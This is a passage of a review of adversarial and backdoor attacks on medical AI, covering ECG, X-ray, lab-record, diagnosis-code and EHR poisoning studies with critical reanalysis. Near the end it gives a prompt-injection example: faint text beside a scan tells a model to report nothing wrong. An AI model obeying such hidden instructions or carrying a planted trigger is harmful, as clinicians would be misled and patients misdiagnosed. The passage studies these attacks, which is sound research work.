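An attacker cannot count on a radiologist using a particular window to view a scan. A DICOM file can suggest one, using fields defined in DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2024), but Debian notes that display software should let users adjust it. The model may use yet another scale. If its developer maps the lung window onto values from 0 to 1, an attack limited to changes of 0.004 can shift a pixel by 6 Hounsfield units. That is one grey level in the lung window and nearly four in the soft-tissue window, so a change of one grey level in the model's input may look larger to a radiologist.

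A change of the same number of grey levels can look stronger on one monitor than on another. DICOM's *Definitions* defines a just-noticeable difference as the smallest difference in brightness that an average person can see in a given target under given viewing conditions. DICOM's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2026) uses as its target a small square of soft-edged stripes on a plain background, with four light-dark cycles per degree of the viewer's field of vision. Manufacturers can use the resulting scale to set up monitors so that equal steps in the image data look about equally large.

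Neither an attacker nor a hospital can use the scale to determine which changes to a scan will go unnoticed. The 2024 edition of the *Grayscale Standard Display Function* acknowledges the "academic nature" of the striped target in a note. It adds that only "spurious results" were known for more realistic targets in complex surroundings, and that these had not been assessed. A radiologist looks for a faint nodule among ribs and blood vessels, where the same difference in brightness may be easier or harder to see than in a pattern of stripes. The threshold also describes an average observer, so some readers will see smaller differences.

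### Why crude noise shows on a heart tracing

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, explain that an attack designed for photographs looks wrong on an ECG because of how the numbers are displayed. Small differences between neighbouring numbers are hard to see as shades in a picture, but they become bumps in a tracing, where each number sets the height of the line. The researchers drew two lists of numbers between −1 and 1, which differed by 0.1 in a few places, both as lines and as strips of grey. The difference stood out far more in the lines.

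Projected gradient descent makes this worse. Each step moves every measurement up or down by the same amount, so the added signal tends to jump between a few fixed heights. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that the result contained square waves, which a heart does not produce. They therefore forced the noise to be smooth:

$$x' = x + \frac{K_1 \ast r + K_2 \ast r + K_3 \ast r + K_4 \ast r + K_5 \ast r}{5}$$

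Here *x* is the original tracing, *x′* is the altered one and *r* is the raw noise. Each *K* is a bell-shaped set of weights, and ∗ stands for smoothing, which replaces each value of the noise with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The five sets covered between 5 and 19 measurements, and 19 measurements last about 0.06 seconds at the recordings' rate of 300 a second. The researchers searched for raw noise that would fool the model after smoothing, rather than smoothing finished noise, which could have weakened it.

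Chen and colleagues reached a similar result by measuring roughness. If δᵢ is the change to the *i*-th measurement, their score is the variance of δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁, the difference between neighbouring changes. Raising an entire tracing by any fixed amount scores zero because the shape stays the same, whereas the pixel-style distances that most researchers use grow with the size of the shift. When 57 online participants compared altered tracings with the original, they judged the smoother version closer than one made by limiting straight-line distance 81% of the time.

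Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer network that had won a public competition in 2017 to classify recordings from a single ECG lead, the kind that smartwatches make. The network classified 88% of test recordings correctly. In a white-box attack, adding smooth noise made it misclassify 74% of the recordings it had originally classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to stroke, the researchers specifically made the network output "normal". *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2020.

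The researchers then gave two tasks to two specialists, one of them an expert in the heart's electrical system. In the first, the specialists looked at 250 pairs of original and altered tracings and decided whether the two tracings in each pair showed the same class of rhythm. On average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%. In the second, they had to pick out the altered tracing from each of 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time with the crude noise and 62% with the smooth noise.

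Han and colleagues call the smooth versions indistinguishable from the originals, but the heart-rhythm expert scored 65% when telling them apart. Someone guessing on 100 pairs would average about 50% and would score 65% or higher less than once in 500 attempts. The other specialist scored 59%, which is closer to chance. So at least one reader could sometimes see the change with the original alongside. The study did not test doctors who saw only the altered tracing.

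The test by Chen and colleagues was closer to ordinary practice. Three cardiologists classified 48 shuffled tracings, made up of 12 originals and three altered versions of each. Every cardiologist put every altered tracing in the same class as its original, even the versions with rows of small peaks, which Chen and colleagues describe as almost impossible in a real heart rhythm. A doctor can therefore see something odd on a tracing and still give the same diagnosis.

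The cardiologists thought that instrument noise might have caused the disturbances. They based their diagnoses on the intervals between beats, which the attack did not change. In clinical use, therefore, the attacker may not need an invisible change. A visible one could be mistaken for the effect of a loose electrode or a poor recording, at least until someone repeats the test.

The noise doesn't have to be exact either. Han and colleagues took one altered tracing, added a little random noise, smoothed it again and repeated this 1,000 times. The network still misclassified all 1,000 versions. Chen and colleagues calculated noise that would still work if it started at the wrong moment in the heartbeat and passed through the filters that ECG machines commonly use. In simulation, it succeeded in at least 97% of attempts for every pair of rhythms.

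Chen and colleagues did not have the equipment to try this on a real signal. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) reports doing so with off-the-shelf hardware, causing a simple research classifier to misclassify a heart rhythm. This is still far from an attack on a patient's device. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), Han's team acknowledged that a hacker would have difficulty repeating their work on data from a real device.

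### Genuine heartbeats in a different order

*ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) describes an attack that changes only the order in which a monitoring system processes heartbeats, leaving the beats themselves unaltered. The system produces a list of plausible classes for each beat instead of a single answer. If the classifier wrongly calls an abnormal beat from the heart's lower chambers "normal", the list may still include "ventricular". On one standard collection of recordings, the list included "ventricular" for 70 to 73% of the ventricular beats that the classifiers had missed.

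The list includes "ventricular" if 1 minus the classifier's probability for it is at most a threshold. Doctors later confirm what each beat was, and the system uses their answers to adjust the threshold. When a beat was ventricular but the list omitted that label, the threshold rises by 0.072, which makes later lists more inclusive. If the list included the label, the threshold falls by 0.008. Between adjustments, the threshold drifts slowly back towards its starting value of 0.92.

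An attacker who can delay messages can exploit this by holding back the feedback about missed beats and bringing forward the feedback about caught ones, so that the threshold is unusually low when a chosen beat arrives. In one recording, the classifier gave the target beat a 9.4% probability of being ventricular, for a score of 0.906. With the feedback in its normal order, the threshold was 0.959 and "ventricular" stayed on the list. The attack lowered the threshold to 0.880, below the beat's score, which removed "ventricular" from the list. Delaying the feedback about a single missed beat would account for most of that fall.

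Vashagh and Vashagh tested their attack on recordings they had not used to design it. The attack removed the ventricular label from 4 of 6 eligible beats with one classifier and 6 of 10 with another, while random reordering within the same limits worked 4.4% and 12.0% of the time. On a second collection of recordings, the attack succeeded on 5 of 15 beats with each classifier. These samples are small, and the attacker had full knowledge of the system. The tests also covered only beats that the classifier had missed and the list had caught.

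Every usual measure of distance between the original and altered tracings would be zero, and a cardiologist opening any of them would see a real heartbeat. But software that checked trustworthy timestamps could detect the new order. Limiting how far each event can move also helps. With a limit of 4 places instead of 8, the attack succeeded on only 1 of the 6 beats.

The attacker exploits the feedback that the system uses to keep adjusting its threshold. The classifier itself is already trained and never changes, so the attack is not clearly either evasion or poisoning. A system with a fixed threshold would not be vulnerable to it.

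### Chest X-rays redrawn by a generator

Other researchers have given up the tight limit on pixel changes and tried to make the altered image look natural. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used a diffusion model, a network that produces pictures by removing noise, guided by a written description. The process has three stages:

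1. The software compresses an X-ray into a compact code and adds noise to the code.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise, guided by a short description of a chest X-ray that contains one made-up word. The software turns the result back into a full picture.
3. A disease classifier reads the new picture. The software adjusts how it translates the description into numbers, in whichever direction makes the classifier's answer more wrong, and the process repeats.

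The generator redraws the whole X-ray, so the attacker never edits pixels directly. There is no fixed limit on how much any single pixel can change, but penalties for differences from the original keep the two images alike. In the published examples, the chest, lungs and outline of the heart look much the same as before. The researchers also tried the two standard gradient attacks. The fast gradient sign method left conspicuous noise across the whole image, and projected gradient descent left weaker but still perceptible noise.

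Pal and colleagues measured the damage by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the redrawn images lowered the AUROC of three classifiers from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. When the classifiers looked for many diseases at once, their AUROC fell from about 0.8 to 0.44–0.49.

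Pal and colleagues conclude that their attack is stronger than the standard ones, but the comparison is doubtful. In their tests, projected gradient descent reduced the AUROC of one atelectasis classifier only from 0.756 to 0.745. Finlayson and colleagues used the white-box version of that attack and reduced AUROC to 0.000 on all three of their tasks, so Pal and colleagues probably ran a weak version of it.

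Redrawing the X-rays may have lowered the classifier's scores simply by blurring the fine detail it relied on. An attack that reliably reversed a classifier's answers would push AUROC towards 0, but most of these scores are closer to 0.5, which blurring alone could also produce. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test X-rays that the same generator had redrawn with no attempt to fool a classifier. They compared their images only with the originals and with those from three other attacks.

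Whether these changes are still imperceptible depends on whether people have to notice a difference in the image or a change in the diagnosis. The redrawn X-rays averaged 0.91 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1, compared with 0.81 for projected gradient descent. A radiologist who switched between an original and its redrawn version might well see differences. Pal and colleagues instead asked a clinician whether the diagnosis had changed. The clinician judged it unchanged for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of those in the multi-disease test.

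In the atelectasis test, most of the images therefore seem to have kept their medical content, even if the change was visible. In the other test, the clinician read about a quarter of the images differently after the attack. The generator may have added or removed visible signs of disease in those images, which would make them forged findings, like the fake tumours that other researchers have shown to radiologists. A classifier that changed its answer on such an image may have been correct, so this test is weaker evidence that the attack fooled the model.

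Some of the changed readings may also be due to the clinician, since doctors do not always read the same X-ray the same way twice. Pal and colleagues do not report how often this clinician's readings of unaltered X-rays changed. They call the check an initial assessment and recommend repeating it with several radiologists of differing experience.

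## Small changes to laboratory values, vital signs and diagnosis codes

An attacker can spread a change to a chest X-ray over tens of thousands of pixels that nobody reads individually. A laboratory report may hold only eight or twenty numbers, and a doctor may read all of them. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that, if the weights are the same size, each field of an eight-field record has to move 6,272 times as far as each pixel of a 224-by-224 image to shift the output equally.

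Clinical measurements, unlike pixels, have different scales, so a single perturbation budget doesn't suit them all in their original units. Blood glucose can differ between patients by more than 100 mg/dL, while blood pH varies by a few tenths. Software therefore usually rescales each field so that its lowest value in the data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A budget of 0.1 then allows a change of about a tenth of each field's range, so the allowed change depends on the most extreme patients. If creatinine in the data runs from 0 to 2 mg/dL, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 0.2 mg/dL. If one patient with kidney failure has a value of 20, the same budget allows a change of 2 mg/dL in every patient's record.

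Some fields, such as diagnosis codes, can't be changed by a small amount, because a patient either has the code or doesn't. Software often gives each category its own column, which holds 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't, so a value of 0.3 describes no possible patient.

### Seven properties of an unnoticed change

He et al. proposed seven properties for judging changes to tables. In the formulas, *x* is the original record, *x′* is the altered record and *xᵢ* is the *i*-th field.

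- Proximity is the distance between the two records, $\|x'-x\|_p$, from the same family of distances that researchers use for images.
- Sparsity is the number of fields that changed, $\sum_i \mathbb{1}(x'_i \neq x_i)$, where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
- Deviation is a distance that allows for how fields normally vary together, $\sqrt{(x'-x)\,V^{-1}(x'-x)^{T}}$. The matrix *V* holds the variance of each field and the covariance of each pair. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance.
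- Sensitivity is $\sum_i |x'_i-x_i|/s_i$, where *sᵢ* is the standard deviation of field *i*. A change counts for more in a field that barely differs between patients.
- Immutability means that fixed facts, such as a date of birth, stay as they were.
- Feasibility means that every value is possible. An age of 200 is not.
- Feature interdependency means that related fields still agree. In one altered record, the age had dropped from 80 to 18 but the age group still read "Greater than 45".

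The last three have no formula. Someone who knows the subject has to judge them from examples.

Two changes of the same size can have very different deviations. For example, haemoglobin and haematocrit are two measures of red blood cells that rise and fall together. If both have a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling and their correlation is 0.9, an attacker who raises both by 1 produces a deviation of 1.03. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 produces a deviation of 4.47, although the straight-line distance is 1.41 in both cases. A doctor would also find the second record odd, because the two values normally move together. But the formula measures distance from the patient's own original record, not from patients in general, so a change with a small deviation score can turn an already unusual record into an impossible one.

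Without the original data, a reader can't calculate proximity or sparsity but can still judge feasibility and interdependency. He et al. justify immutability partly on ethical grounds, because changing a person's sex or ethnic group to influence a decision would be unfair. An attacker may not care about fairness but has a practical reason to leave these fields alone, since staff would probably notice if a man's record described him as a woman.

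### A diabetes record under attack

He and colleagues tried five attacks on three simple models that predicted diabetes from eight numbers. Two were the standard gradient attacks, with a budget of 0.3. The other three, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and LowProFool, have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that will flip the prediction. Apart from one combination of attack and model that hardly ever worked, the attacks altered an average of 7.4 to 8 of the eight fields, treating the record like an image, in which changing every value slightly has no drawback.

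The table shows six of the eight fields for one patient whom the model had classified as not having diabetes. After each attack, the model classified the patient as diabetic.

| Field | Original | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | LowProFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 74 | 136.88 | 191.86 | 199 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 68 | 62.84 | 58.71 | 55.53 |
| Skin fold (mm) | 28 | 29.65 | 31.59 | 32.81 |
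| Insulin (mIU/L) | 45 | 43.81 | 13.43 | 2.65 |
| Body mass index | 29.7 | 45.97 | 59.85 | 67.10 |
| Age | 23 | 23.24 | 36.93 | 41.69 |

LowProFool is the only one of the five attacks designed for tabular data, yet it produced the most extreme record. It raised one patient's body mass index from 29.7 to 67.10, which for someone 1.65 metres tall means going from 81 to 183 kilograms. He and colleagues call the values of 59.85 and 67.10 unrealistic. A few real people do have a body mass index that high, so the stronger objection is that any doctor who had met this patient would know the value was wrong. LowProFool gave a second patient the same glucose and body mass index, 199 and 67.10, which suggests that it had reached an upper limit on each field.

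The Carlini–Wagner attack changed all eight fields in every record but had the smallest overall distance from the original records. A screen that shows only whole numbers would hide some of the changes, such as the one that made an age 23.24. The glucose of 136.88 is still below 140, the upper limit of the normal range for the test, but the body mass index of almost 46 would reveal that the record had been altered.

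It is also doubtful that the model made a mistake on the other two versions. The glucose readings come from a test in which 200 or more indicates diabetes, and LowProFool stopped at 199. "Diabetes" may be a sensible output for a very obese patient with that reading. The attacker has falsified the evidence, as with the earlier creatinine result, rather than exposed a flaw in the model.

The attacks' moderate success rates on the diabetes data, about 73 to 78% for nearly every combination of model and attack, are misleading. He and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model's answer on the altered record differs from the true label, and they include records that the model had got wrong before the attack. As in the cancer-imaging tests of Joel and colleagues, an attack that flips every answer also corrects the model's mistakes, so its success rate equals the model's original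 accuracy. Logistic regression, one of the three models, was 76.6% accurate on the diabetes data, and the five attacks on it scored between 75.0% and 78.1%. On breast cancer records it was 98.2% accurate, and the best attacks scored 98.4%. The small differences probably arise because the attack scores are consistent with a slightly smaller set of patients than the accuracy figures, 128 instead of 154 for diabetes.

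A score of 75% therefore means the attack flipped almost every answer, not that a quarter of the patients were safe. An attack that does nothing would still get a score equal to the model's error rate. Carlini–Wagner scored 25.8% against a model with an error rate of 23.4%, so it changed hardly any answers.

The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt the study's conclusion that there is a trade-off between an attack succeeding and going unnoticed. He and colleagues inferred this from their finding that successful attacks tended to involve larger changes than unsuccessful ones. But if nearly every answer flipped, most of the "unsuccessful" records were ones that the model had originally got wrong and now got right. Models tend to make mistakes on borderline cases, where a small change is enough to flip the answer, so this could explain the difference without any trade-off.

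### Predicting death in intensive care

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked only records that the model had classified correctly, which avoids this problem. They built 37,559 series from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from the critical care units of one American hospital. Each series covered 48 hours and included six vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and 13 laboratory tests. A neural network that reads the hours in order predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. It flagged 81% of the patients who died, but only 41% of the patients it flagged died.

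The researchers wanted an attack that changed few entries. An attack that nudges everything could add signs of diseases that the patient never had. They searched for an altered record *X′* that minimises

$$\max\big\{[\mathrm{Logit}(X')]_{y}-[\mathrm{Logit}(X')]_{\tilde{y}},\;-\kappa\big\}+\lambda\,\|X'-X\|_1$$

The logits are the network's raw scores for "alive" and "deceased". The first term is the logit of the original answer *y* minus the logit of the attacker's answer *ỹ*, and it falls as the attack gets closer to working. The constant κ, usually 0, sets how far the logit of *ỹ* must exceed that of *y* before widening the gap stops lowering this term. The second term is the sum of the absolute sizes of all the changes, multiplied by λ, which sets how heavily changes are penalized.

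After each step of the search, the software shrinks every change by λ and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. With λ at 0.02, for example, a change of 0.10 becomes 0.08 and a change of 0.015 disappears. This leaves a few larger changes instead of many tiny ones. Sun and colleagues repeated the search with different values of λ and kept the result that best balanced the number of changes against their size.

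The researchers rescaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1. For more than half of the patients, they could change the model's prediction from "alive" to "deceased" by altering about 3% of the entries, none by more than 0.15. Changing a prediction from "deceased" to "alive", which could hide that a patient is dying, was harder. The alterations tended to fall in the last few hours before the prediction, and they could be smaller for patients near the model's cutoff.

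For one patient, the attack raised the carbon dioxide value and lowered the creatinine and sodium values, which made the model falsely predict death. Lower creatinine usually means the kidneys are clearing waste better, so a doctor would be unlikely to see the drop as a sign of approaching death. This false prediction is better evidence of a flaw in the model than a diabetes prediction for a patient whose glucose has more than doubled.

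Sun and colleagues used the attack to find the measurements on which a mistake would matter most, not to show how someone might harm a patient. Sodium ranked first when they changed the prediction from "alive" to "deceased", and creatinine ranked first for the reverse change. They suggest that staff could take extra care with such measurements and use the scores to decide how often to repeat costly laboratory tests.

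The attack search chose the worst entries and the worst direction for each, whereas accidental errors go both ways and partly cancel, like the random noise in the earlier X-ray example. If 27 independent errors were each equally likely to go up or down, the chance that all of them would go in the directions the attacker chose is about 1 in 134 million. The scores show where the model is weak, but measuring how often a laboratory mistake flips a prediction would require a test with realistic random errors.

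### Why editing the chart is not the same attack

The network took a value for every measurement in every hour, but hospitals don't usually measure things like creatinine hourly, so Sun and colleagues filled each gap with the patient's own average for that measurement. They also replaced extreme readings, usually with the patient's previous value. Earlier researchers, whose approach Sun and colleagues describe, had averaged all the readings within each hour. As a result, many of the numbers the attack changed had never appeared in a patient's chart.

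Suppose a laboratory measured a patient's creatinine four times in 48 hours, and the software filled in the other 44 hours with the average. If an intruder raises one of the four results by 0.4 mg/dL, the average and all 44 filled-in entries rise by 0.1 mg/dL, so one edit changes 45 entries. The intruder cannot raise one filled-in hour without raising the others, although the attack was free to change each hour separately. An edit that is too large may have no direct effect, because the software will treat the value as an outlier and replace it.

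To copy the published attack exactly, an intruder would have to alter the table inside the prediction software after the software had filled in missing values. Someone who can edit only the chart would have to find changes that still work after the software fills in missing values and averages the data. Such changes may exist, and a single edit that changes 45 table entries could even help the attacker, but Sun and colleagues did not test either possibility.

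### Measurement error as a threshold

The table has 912 entries (19 × 48), so 3% is about 27. The attack may change each of these by up to 0.15 of the measurement's range. Sun and colleagues do not report the ranges, but their cleaning rule sets an approximate ceiling. It treated readings as outliers if they were more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the readings) above or below that middle half. The remaining readings span at most four interquartile ranges, so each change is at most 0.6 of an interquartile range. This is smaller than the ordinary difference between a patient with a fairly low reading and one with a fairly high reading in the same unit.

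Whether such a change could pass as a laboratory error depends on the test. American rules known as CLIA require laboratories to measure samples from an outside testing programme, which scores their results against a target value. According to Westgard's *2025 CLIA Acceptance Limits for Proficiency Testing*, these programmes began using revised limits on how far a result may be from the target on 1 January 2025. The American Proficiency Institute's *CLIA Regulated Analytes* (2026) gives the current limits as ±4 mmol/L for sodium and ±0.3 mmol/L for potassium. Westgard shows that the sodium limit did not change and the potassium limit was previously ±0.5 mmol/L. For creatinine, Westgard's *CLIA Requirements for Analytical Quality* gives the older limit of ±0.3 mg/dL or ±15%, whichever is greater.

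The ranges in this comparison are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| Test | Assumed range | 0.15 of the range | US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 128–148 mmol/L | 3.0 | ±4 |
| Potassium | 2.6–5.4 mmol/L | 0.42 | ±0.3 (±0.5 before 2025) |
| Creatinine | 0.2–2.6 mg/dL | 0.36 | ±0.3 or ±15% before 2025 |

With these ranges, the largest allowed change to sodium is within the error a laboratory can make and still pass its test. The same budget allows a change to potassium that exceeds the current limit but would have passed in 2024. For creatinine, the largest allowed change exceeds even the older limit in any patient whose true value is below 2.4 mg/dL. That change is also larger than the 0.3 mg/dL rise that defines acute kidney injury, so it could alter the diagnosis as well as the model's output.

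Measurement error is an attractive threshold because a repeat test could have given the altered number, as with the creatinine result that rose from 1.28 to 1.31. But the regulatory limits are a loose measure of that error. CMS, the US agency that sets them, intended them for scoring laboratories in proficiency tests. They mark the largest error a laboratory can make and still pass, and a good laboratory's repeat measurements usually agree much more closely.

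A change within the permitted error can still be noticeable. Many laboratories treat 135 to 145 mmol/L as normal for sodium, so the screen may mark a result as low if an intruder changes it from 136 to 133, but not if they change it from 141 to 138. The permitted error also applies to each number separately. If an attacker shifts 27 entries in the direction that suits them, each change may be within its own limit, but the record as a whole may still be very unlikely.

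Many fields have no measurement error to hide behind. An age is right or wrong, and so is a code for a hip fracture.

### Swapping related diagnosis codes

*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) altered lists of diagnosis and drug codes instead of measurements. It attacked survival models, which estimate the time until a patient has a given event and rank patients by urgency. The event here was acute kidney injury. The records came from 77,809 patients at a university medical centre, with an average of 66 codes each.

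This black-box attack can remove a code, add one or replace one with a related code. It finds related codes using the official classifications, which put similar diseases or drugs on the same branch. Codes on the same branch may still contradict each other, as with type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which almost never appear in the same patient's record. The attack therefore accepts a related code only if it is common enough among patients who have the original code, with a cutoff of 75% in the experiments.

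It then gives every possible change a score:

$$h=\Delta F\cdot e^{\lambda S}$$

Δ*F* is how far the change moves the predicted survival time, *S* is how similar the record stays, and λ sets the weight given to similarity. The software makes the highest-scoring changes first. It stops when the prediction has moved far enough or when any further change would take the whole record's similarity below 0.90.

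Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues tested the attack on four models, using data from 3,549 patients. They measured the damage with the concordance index, which is roughly the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. The index is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing.

| Model | Before | Random code changes | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.084 |
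| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.057 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.475 | 0.059 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.332 | 0.069 |

After the attack, the models ranked more than nine in ten pairs of patients in the wrong order. When the researchers altered only the records of the 565 patients known to have developed kidney injury, CoxCC's concordance index still fell to 0.149.

These scores depend on knowing when each patient's kidney injury actually happened, which a real attacker wouldn't know in advance. To reverse the ranking, the software sorts those 565 patients by that time and then pushes each prediction to the wrong side of the others. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might know from early medical judgement which patients are more urgent, but that would be much rougher information. An attacker who wants to move just one patient up the list doesn't need this information. In the researchers'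 example of this simpler task, the patient's record had 44 codes, and the attack removed two, replaced four and added five. The predicted time fell from 6.03 to 4.32, which made the patient look more urgent, while the true time was 6.86.

The similarity score was still 0.96 after eleven changes to a record of 44 codes, a quarter of the total. The score comes from a neural network that turns the original and altered records into lists of numbers and compares them. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues argue that this is better than counting changes, as earlier attacks on health records did, because some codes matter more than others. But the network's measure of similarity comes from training on a survival-prediction task, and they report no check by clinicians.

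Judging by the individual changes, clinicians might disagree with the score. In the example, the attack replaced a code for barbiturates with one for benzodiazepines. Both are sedatives, but a pharmacist would not treat them as the same drug. The diagnosis the attack added most often, in 12.4% of cases, was a heart attack. Such a code may be statistically unsurprising beside other heart codes, and a clerk might accept it, but the patient or a doctor who knows the patient would probably object.

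### Checking altered answers against medical rules

Explicit medical rules can also keep altered records believable. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, used 247 of them to check and repair altered answers. One rule allows pregnancy only in women aged 15 to 50. Others set limits on single values or require related conditions to appear together.

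The target was a system that predicts whether a person will die within four years. It asks at most eight questions, choosing each one based on the answers so far. Liu trained and tested it on 50 fields from a US health survey with 182,630 participants. The system was 89% accurate. Only 4.5% of participants died, so always predicting survival would have been more accurate but would have identified no one at risk.

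Liu ran six white-box attacks, with seven budgets each, on 1,000 people whom the system had classified correctly. Averaged over the budgets, the attacks changed between 33% and 65% of the predictions. These averages include very large changes, since the fields ran from −1 to 1 and the largest budget, 2.0, let a value move across its whole range. Liu included such changes as extreme cases and acknowledges that clinicians could easily spot them.

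The smallest budget, 0.1, is more informative. It allows a change of about 3.4 years in age or 1.5 in body mass index, and the attacks succeeded in 18 to 37% of cases. Even this result is hard to interpret, because many of the fields record yes-or-no answers, such as whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes. If "no" is −1 and "yes" is 1, a change of 0.1 turns "no" into −0.9, which is not a possible answer. Changing the answer to "yes" takes the full budget of 2.0.

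In Liu's tests, 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and budget passed an initial check that values were within physiological limits. Liu reports this as a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible records, although it is a percentage of combinations, not records. Thirty-five combinations preserved the expected correlations, and 40 satisfied all the rules after software repaired the violations.

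Some of the rules could not have had much effect. Several concern blood glucose or blood pressure, which are not among the 50 survey fields. Others compare the correlation between two fields with its expected value, but correlation is measured across a group of people, so it cannot show whether one person's answers are consistent with each other.

A repaired record can still be implausible. In one of Liu's examples, an attack lowers the body mass index of a 25-year-old from 35 to 18, and the software raises it to 22.5 because 18 is too low. The new value is healthy, but it would mean the patient had lost more than a third of their weight, and anyone who had seen them recently would know it was false.

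### Triggers made of missing values

A poisoning attack can plant a backdoor, which makes the trained model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a record contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in models that used 17 measurements over 48 hours to predict death, again using MIMIC-III.

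Their trigger was a small change to the measured values. The researchers generated changes that followed each measurement's usual behaviour over time, so the change to height stayed almost constant while the change to blood pressure drifted. Random noise would have been conspicuous because it would have made a patient's height jump from hour to hour. They limited each measurement's change to a Mahalanobis distance of 2, the same kind of distance as the deviation property. A random series of 48 values would have an average distance of 6.89. When they poisoned 5% of the training records, the trigger worked at least 97% of the time. The evidence that nobody would notice the trigger consists of pictures in which the clean and poisoned tables look alike.

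About 57% of the entries in these tables are empty, because staff in an emergency do not record everything every hour. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used the gaps as the trigger. Software commonly fills each gap with the last known value and gives the model a second table, called a mask, that marks measured entries with 1 and filled-in entries with 0. The mask often improves predictions, since doctors order more tests when they are worried.

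The attacker chooses one mask as the trigger. In the poisoned training records, the attacker deletes measurements where the trigger has a 0 and, where it has a 1, inserts the value that the software would have filled in. The attacker also reverses each record's label. A model trained on these records learns to associate the pattern of gaps with the false label. To use the backdoor later, the attacker must give a chosen patient's record the same pattern. The attack needs no medical knowledge because the attacker doesn't have to invent believable measurements.

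With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked 98% of the time on the simplest of four models. The trigger made of altered values needed 3% for the same result. In a training set of 15,000 hospital stays, those rates would mean 60 and 450 poisoned records. With 2% poisoned, all four models did worse than guessing on records that carried the trigger. Their scores on clean records fell by only about 0.01 on average, so a developer testing a model on clean data would see almost nothing wrong.

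The researchers could also target the backdoor at one group of patients. They poisoned the records of patients who weighed more than 80 kilograms, and added the same trigger to some lighter patients' records without changing the labels. The models learned to respond to the trigger mainly in heavier patients, though less reliably in some combinations.

A mask filled with random gaps would look strange, because real gaps follow ward routines. Joe and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to produce realistic masks. Their benchmark was the median similarity between pairs of genuine masks, which about half of genuine pairs exceed by definition. Of the pairs that combined a genuine mask with an artificial one, 45% exceeded it. They conclude that someone inspecting the data by hand would be very unlikely to detect the trigger, but they did not test this with human inspectors.

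The comparison also covers only one pair of masks at a time, so it would not detect that the attack gives many patients the same mask. Two real patients would rarely match on all 816 entries of a mask, so a simple search for duplicates might find 60 records with identical gaps, even if each looks normal by itself. Using the backdoor means deleting real measurements from a current patient's chart, and nurses or doctors looking for those numbers may enter them again, which would break the pattern.

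None of He and colleagues' seven properties measures changes to which values are missing. A trigger that makes such changes can leave every visible number possible and consistent with the others. Such a trigger requires a model that takes the mask as input, and Joe and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may be much less effective against a model that doesn't.

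## Changed wording and hidden instructions in clinical text

Clinical text gives an attacker more to change than laboratory values and diagnosis codes, which fill a limited number of fields. A discharge summary, the account of a hospital stay that doctors write when a patient leaves, can run to more than a thousand words, and each sentence can be worded in many ways. An attacker has three quite different ways to try to mislead a model that reads such text.

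| Change | Example | Clinical meaning | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording or misspelling | "Back pain" becomes "lumbago" | Meant to stay the same, but may shift | Anyone with the original, or a reader who finds the wording odd |
| Look-alike characters | A Latin "a" becomes the Cyrillic letter of the same shape | The same for every human reader | Nobody by eye, but software can |
| Hidden instruction | Faint text beside a scan tells a model to report nothing wrong | The patient's findings stay as they were | Anyone who manages to see the text |

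A hidden instruction is a form of prompt injection. Unlike rewording or look-alike characters, it does not change the evidence that a model reads. It works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they receive instructions and data through the same input. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, where the instruction is in the user's message, from indirect injection, where it is inside other material.

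### Synonyms that are not quite synonyms

"Lumbago" means pain in the lower back, so it is the wrong word for a patient whose pain is between the shoulder blades. ICD-9, the set of diagnosis codes that American hospitals used until 2015, has one code for lumbago and another for unspecified backache, so replacing one term with the other could change the correct bill. Under a strict test, two terms are synonyms only if they are true of exactly the same patients. The same test applies when doctors choose the wording that an insurer is most likely to approve.

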